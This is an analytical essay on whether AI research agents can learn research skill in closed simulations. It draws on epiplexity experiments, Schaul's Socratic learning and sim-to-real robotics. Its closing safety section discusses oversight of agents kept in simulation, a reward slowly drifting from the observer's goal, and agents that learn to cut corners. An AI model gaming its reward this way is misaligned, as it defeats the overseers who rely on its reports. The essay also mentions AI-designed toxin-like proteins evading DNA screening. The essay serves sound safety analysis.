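Mathematicians did learn something from that proof. AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's game-playing program, also learned something when it started with only the rules of chess and, according to Marginal Revolution, surpassed a leading chess program in nine hours. Silver and Sutton present AlphaProof as an early success of learning from experience. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs by people and generated a hundred million more by working with a proof checker. But a proof checker is a closed simulation, since all its responses follow from rules that people programmed.

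Finzi and colleagues trace the puzzle to standard information theory's assumption that whoever receives the data has unlimited computing power. The rules of chess and a champion's understanding of the game are equivalent for such a receiver but very different for anyone else, and computation can turn the rules into that understanding.

Their alternative measure, *epiplexity*, is for a learner with a limited amount of computing time. It starts from the program P that describes the data X most briefly within that time, which means the one with the lowest total of

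length of P in bits + average of log₂(1/P(X)).

Epiplexity is the first term, the length of the best program, and it represents the structure that the learner can extract. The second term is the number of bits needed to specify the data once the learner has the program, and it represents whatever still looks random to that learner.

Finzi and colleagues tested this on rows of 64 black or white cells. A fixed rule sets each cell's next colour from its current colour and those of its two neighbours. The researchers applied each of three rules 48 times and trained language models to predict the final row from the first.

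| Rule | A cell's next colour | Structure the models extracted | What still looked random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | The opposite of its left neighbour's colour | Little | Little |
| 30 | Black if the left neighbour is black or at least one of the other two cells is, but not both | Almost none | Almost everything |
| 54 | Changes if at least one neighbour is black | A lot | Some |

The three rules are about equally short and take the same compute to run, but only rule 54 kept the models learning. A designer who writes a simple rule can therefore end up with a world that has much more to learn than the designer knew about, or just as easily with one that has nothing to learn.

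Another of their experiments more closely resembles a simulated laboratory. A program applied rule 30 four times to a row of 32 cells, and Finzi and colleagues hid some of the starting cells from the model. The program only had to run forwards, but to predict the outcome well, the model had to infer the hidden cells from the part of the outcome it had already seen. It learned to do this, apparently by considering every possible combination of hidden cells and dropping those that didn't fit, though the computing required grew exponentially with the number of hidden cells. So a model can learn a kind of reasoning from a simulator's output that nobody programmed into the simulator. Lorup's generator in *Openhagen Worlds* also runs only forwards, from hidden causes to readings, and the agent has to reason from the readings back to the causes.

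Finzi and colleagues note that epiplexity measures how much structure a model picks up, not whether that structure is useful for a given task, so what a model learns from rule 54 may be no help with superconductors.

### Which facts are missing

The second premise is true, but it covers different kinds of facts that a closed simulation can't supply. Some are chance details, such as which bottle of reagent is contaminated or how fast a particular furnace drifts. Others may depend on laws that nobody has discovered.

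Other facts follow from known laws but would take too much computation to derive. Storing the exact quantum state of 300 interacting electron spins generally requires about 2³⁰⁰ numbers, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Yet a laboratory can cool a sample containing vastly more electrons and measure its resistance in a day. These limits on computing make experiments worth running even when the laws are already known, just as they make a closed system worth learning from.

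However, existing records may imply more than anyone has noticed. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Michael Nielsen* mentions Einstein's claim that he worked out special relativity before hearing of the Michelson–Morley experiment, which textbooks usually present as the theory's motivation. Einstein did have Maxwell's equations, which summed up decades of earlier experiments. The superintelligence in Fedus's example would have the whole literature to work from, so it might get further by thinking than Fedus allows, though nobody knows how much further.

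Observation can also favour the wrong theory for a long time. In the third century BC, Aristarchus proposed that the Earth goes round the Sun. The Athenians objected that the stars would then appear to shift during the year, and nobody could see them shift. The shift was real but far too small for the naked eye, and astronomers first measured it in 1838. An agent rewarded for agreeing with the best measurements available would have been rewarded for the wrong theory for about 2,000 years.

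### What a closed system needs in order to improve

The third premise is about rewards, and Tom Schaul of Google DeepMind has examined it in the most detail. Schaul (2024), in *Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games*, imagines an agent inside a system that takes in no new information, and an observer outside who judges the agent's performance but can't influence it. The reward therefore has to come from a proxy inside the system. Schaul argues that the agent can master any ability the observer wants if three conditions hold:

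- *Feedback*: the internal reward is informative enough to learn from and stays in line with what the observer wants.
- *Coverage*: the agent's experience remains broad enough to include everything the observer cares about.
- *Scale*: the agent has enough computing power and memory.

Schaul's example is a sealed system containing an agent, the proof checker Lean and a list of theorems and conjectures. The agent earns a reward of 1 for each new proof of a listed statement. It can also state and prove its own lemmas, which may help with later proofs but earn nothing, so it has no reason to pile up trivial ones. The observer waits for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Two years later Alpöge and Claude produced one, although not in such a system.

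Schaul judged in 2024 that none of the usual ways of training language models gave good enough feedback for a closed system working in ordinary language. Predicting text keeps a model tied to real data but doesn't take it beyond that data. Human preferences require people outside the system, and a policy can exploit a reward model that imitates those preferences. Schaul acknowledges that mathematics avoids most of this difficulty.

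How the conditions apply to laboratory science depends on what the observer wants. If the observer wants a real superconductor, the feedback condition is an obstacle, because the simulator's errors become part of the agent's goal. Reinforcement learning can't fix this, since it uses feedback to correct the agent's behaviour but doesn't correct the feedback itself. Simulation works better if the observer wants an agent that is good at investigating things, because the answers hidden in simulated worlds are right by construction. The main worry is then coverage, or whether those worlds include the kinds of problems that arise in real laboratories.

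### Why missing facts do not mean missing skill

So the third premise holds for facts about the real world, but the argument's conclusion doesn't follow. A designer who doesn't know a fact can vary it across simulated worlds. Suppose the agent has to report whether a compound superconducts. A correct report earns a reward of 1, and running a reliable test subtracts 0.1 from the reward.

| Policy | Average reward if every simulated compound superconducts | Average reward if half of them do | Reward in a real laboratory if the compound does not |
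|---|---|---|---|
| Says "yes" without testing | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Tests, then reports the result | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Training teaches the policy to recite the answer if the designer builds in only one, but to run the test if the designer varies the answer. By the data processing inequality, a policy trained on varied answers contains no information about the real compound when training ends. It obtains that information by running the test in the real laboratory, with its weights frozen.

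Three claims are easy to run together here, and the premises establish only one of them.

| Claim | Do the premises establish it? |
|---|---|
| Discovering new facts about the world takes experiments | Yes, except for facts that existing records and known laws already imply |
| Acquiring research skill takes real experiments during training | No |
| A model that acquired the skill in simulation can't use it on real experiments while its weights are frozen | No |

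The examples of Fedus's superintelligence and the property with scattered values support the claim about facts. Çubuk's claim that models must learn inquiry by working with real physics is about training, and it needs separate evidence.

There is a reasonable case for training a research agent entirely in closed simulations. However, the test in the table is always accurate, and a policy that practised only with accurate instruments would learn to test once and accept the result. Adding faulty instruments would prepare it only for faults that the designer had foreseen, because the ways evidence goes wrong in real laboratories are also facts about the world, and the inequality applies to them too. A policy that has met hundreds of different faults might still learn a general habit of checking surprising results by another method. Whether that habit would be good enough has to be settled by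 experiment rather than by information theory.

The claim about frozen models looks the weakest of the three. As far as OpenAI has disclosed, GPT-5's weights did not change while it improved Ginkgo's protein recipe over six rounds of live results. Google DeepMind's Co-Scientist uses six Gemini-based agents to propose and debate hypotheses, and researchers have confirmed several in the laboratory. Ryan Kosai, whose start-up makes software for designing experiments, stresses in R&D World's *AI co-scientist startup CTO on 'hypothesis slop,' deterministic code* that people still did the bench work. NVIDIA's *ENPIRE* notes that coding agents still succeed mostly in digital environments. It gives them a repeatable physical routine in which they reset the scene, run a robot, check the outcome and revise.

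However, none of these models learned only from closed simulations. They were all trained on a great deal of human writing, including accounts of centuries of experiments and what went wrong in them. They show that a model can work with live results it never trained on, but not that it could have learned to do so from simulated laboratories alone.

### Practice across thousands of environments

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), the founders of Mechanize, a company that builds training environments for AI developers, predict that training across thousands of varied digital environments will enable agents to pick up new tasks from a few examples. In *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL*, they compare reinforcement learning with language models before GPT-3, when developers adjusted each model for one narrow task. OpenAI then found that a large enough model trained on varied text could pick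 up new tasks from a few examples. If they are right about agents, this would answer Silver and Sutton's historical point, since the agents that mastered Go and StarCraft usually practised a single game.

They also estimate how much practice this would take. DeepSeek-R1 trained on about 600,000 mathematics problems, which would take a person roughly six years without a break at five minutes each. A reinforcement learning run with a thousand times as much computing would need around 6,000 years, which they round to 10,000. Robots working at human pace would need 10,000 laboratories for a year. Even someone who accepts everything Çubuk says about real physics would therefore have to get most of the practice outside physical laboratories.

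Barnett and colleagues would rely mainly on *replication training*, in which the agent receives a detailed specification of an existing program and has to write one that behaves identically. This teaches care, persistence and recovery from mistakes over long tasks. But the software already exists, so the agent never has to work out what is true or what is worth building. They doubt that replication training would match people's open-ended abilities, and suggest it may be a bridge to some later method. Software is also unusually well suited to training in simulation, because a program written in training runs the same way afterwards, whereas a simulated furnace may not behave like a real one.

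Schaul makes a similar but more general proposal, in which the agent plays many narrow games and a separate critic judges which ones are worth playing. The games are narrow because it is easier to write a reliable score for one of them than for research as a whole. The critic only has to detect eventually whether a game is doing more good than harm, but it would still need some evidence from outside the games to judge whether they help with real research.

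Both companies have a stake in the answer. Mechanize supplies digital environments and ultimately wants to make it possible to automate all valuable work in the economy. Periodic had raised $300 million to build laboratories by the time it launched.

### Simulators that are accurate enough

Robotics has the best evidence that a policy can learn in simulation and then work in the physical world. OpenAI trained a robot hand in simulation to manipulate a Rubik's cube, one of the successes on Silver and Sutton's list, and the hand then handled a real cube, though not reliably. In a discussion of tasks for which this kind of practice works, Understanding AI's *robot startups are trying everything* describes how the company Figure had a virtual copy of its humanoid robot attempt to walk millions of times.

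*SimFoundry* (2026) compared simulated and real results for five types of policy on seven tasks in which a robot handles objects. The correlation averaged 0.911, where 1 would be a perfect match. The simulator also seldom ranked two policies in the wrong order when their real performance differed much, and correct ranking is what matters most for training that compares attempts with each other. Policies trained in simulation then controlled real robots without further practice. Their average success rate rose by 17% when variations on the simulated objects were added, by 21% with varied scenes, and by 40% with varied tasks. These gains fit the prediction about varied environments, at least for robots.

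Russ Tedrake, a roboticist at MIT, says in MIT's *AI agents create virtual playgrounds to help robots get crucial training data* (2026) that the physics in simulators has improved a lot, but that one remaining challenge is filling them with scenes rich and varied enough to capture the real world. In Schaul's terms, this is a shortage of coverage. World Labs' *Real-to-sim-to-real (R2S2R) as a scalable engine for training and evaluating robot policies* (2026) says the gap between a compelling demonstration and reliable operation is wide because conditions and physical contact vary from one trial to the next.

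Research is harder to simulate than walking because simulators are most trustworthy for systems scientists already understand, where they have the least to discover. Engineers know the mechanics of a walking robot, and most of what they don't know is the values of quantities such as friction and weight, which they can vary over a plausible range. In a search for new superconductors, scientists don't know the physics that determines the outcome.

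A good correlation can also break down during training, as it did for LM2LM's predictor. A simulator that matches reality for five ordinary policies may not match it for a policy that has had thousands of chances to find the simulator's weak points.

### How much real contact a mixed scheme needs

The practical alternative to a closed simulation is to combine simulation with physical experiments. *Taking the Bitter Lesson Seriously* (Pandey, 2025) describes how Periodic might do this. A language model would propose materials and earn reward for a higher critical temperature, the temperature below which a material superconducts. A simulation would give quick feedback on some proposals, and robots would make and measure others to obtain the true value.

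The data processing inequality sets a minimum for the number of real experiments. Suppose exactly one of 1,024 recipes works, and existing records give no hint which. Finding it takes 10 bits of information, and an experiment that only passes or fails supplies at most 1 bit, so the agent needs at least ten experiments. Ten are enough only if each can test half the remaining recipes together. Testing them one at a time in a furnace would take about 512 experiments on average.

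The minimum number of real results needed depends on how much the simulator is missing, not on how many attempts the policy makes, so a small number, such as LM2LM's 200, can sometimes support a very large amount of training.

Finding out that a simulator has stopped being useful takes fewer experiments than repairing it. Suppose a laboratory makes 50 pairs of proposed materials and checks whether the simulator ranked each pair correctly. A simulator that is right 70% of the time would rank about 35 pairs correctly. One that ranks at random would get 35 or more right only about three times in a thousand. At the A-Lab's pace, making the 100 samples would take five days.

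The laboratory would have to repeat the check as the policy changed, so no fixed number of experiments would remain enough. Silver and Sutton argue that any fixed procedure for generating training data will fall behind as an agent improves, and a fixed set of test materials has the same weakness.

### What depends on the answer for safety

An agent in a closed simulation can mix the wrong chemicals without hurting anyone. The developer can stop it, rewind it or delete it, and can inspect everything it does before it touches any real equipment. If training in closed simulations can't produce competent researchers, developers who want them have a reason to give up these advantages and train agents in the real world.

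The difference would be greatest early in training, when a policy's proposals are worst. A run of 25,600 live experiments includes thousands of proposals from a policy that has hardly begun to learn. In a mixed scheme with 200 live experiments, people could read every proposal before the robots carried it out.

Automatic filters cannot safely replace those people. Marginal Revolution also reports that Microsoft researchers used AI to design proteins that might mimic poisons such as ricin, to test whether companies that make DNA to order would notice. One screening program missed more than 75% of the potential toxins. A laboratory that can order DNA could turn such a design from a file in a simulation into a real substance.

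Silver and Sutton acknowledge that agents acting in the world for long periods give people fewer opportunities to intervene, and that agents that think less like humans may be harder to understand. But they add that an agent that learns from experience could notice when people are worried or unhappy and change its behaviour, and that developers could gradually correct a faulty reward as its effects appear. Such corrections depend on faults appearing while they are still small.

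An agent's aims can still go wrong in a closed system. Schaul warns that the internal reward can gradually diverge from what the observer wants, with nothing inside the system to reveal it. In practice, Schaul expects developers of very capable AI to keep checking the process and step in when necessary. Containment also ends when the developer deploys the agent, and an agent that learned to cut corners in simulated laboratories could keep doing so in real ones.

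Silver and Sutton add that the time experiments take may act as a "natural brake" on how fast AI can improve itself, since even an AI-designed drug needs trials that can't be finished overnight. This would slow training only if agents have to learn research skills from real experiments. If they can learn those skills in simulation, developers could train capable research agents as fast as their computers allow, and experiments would slow only the discoveries those agents make afterwards.
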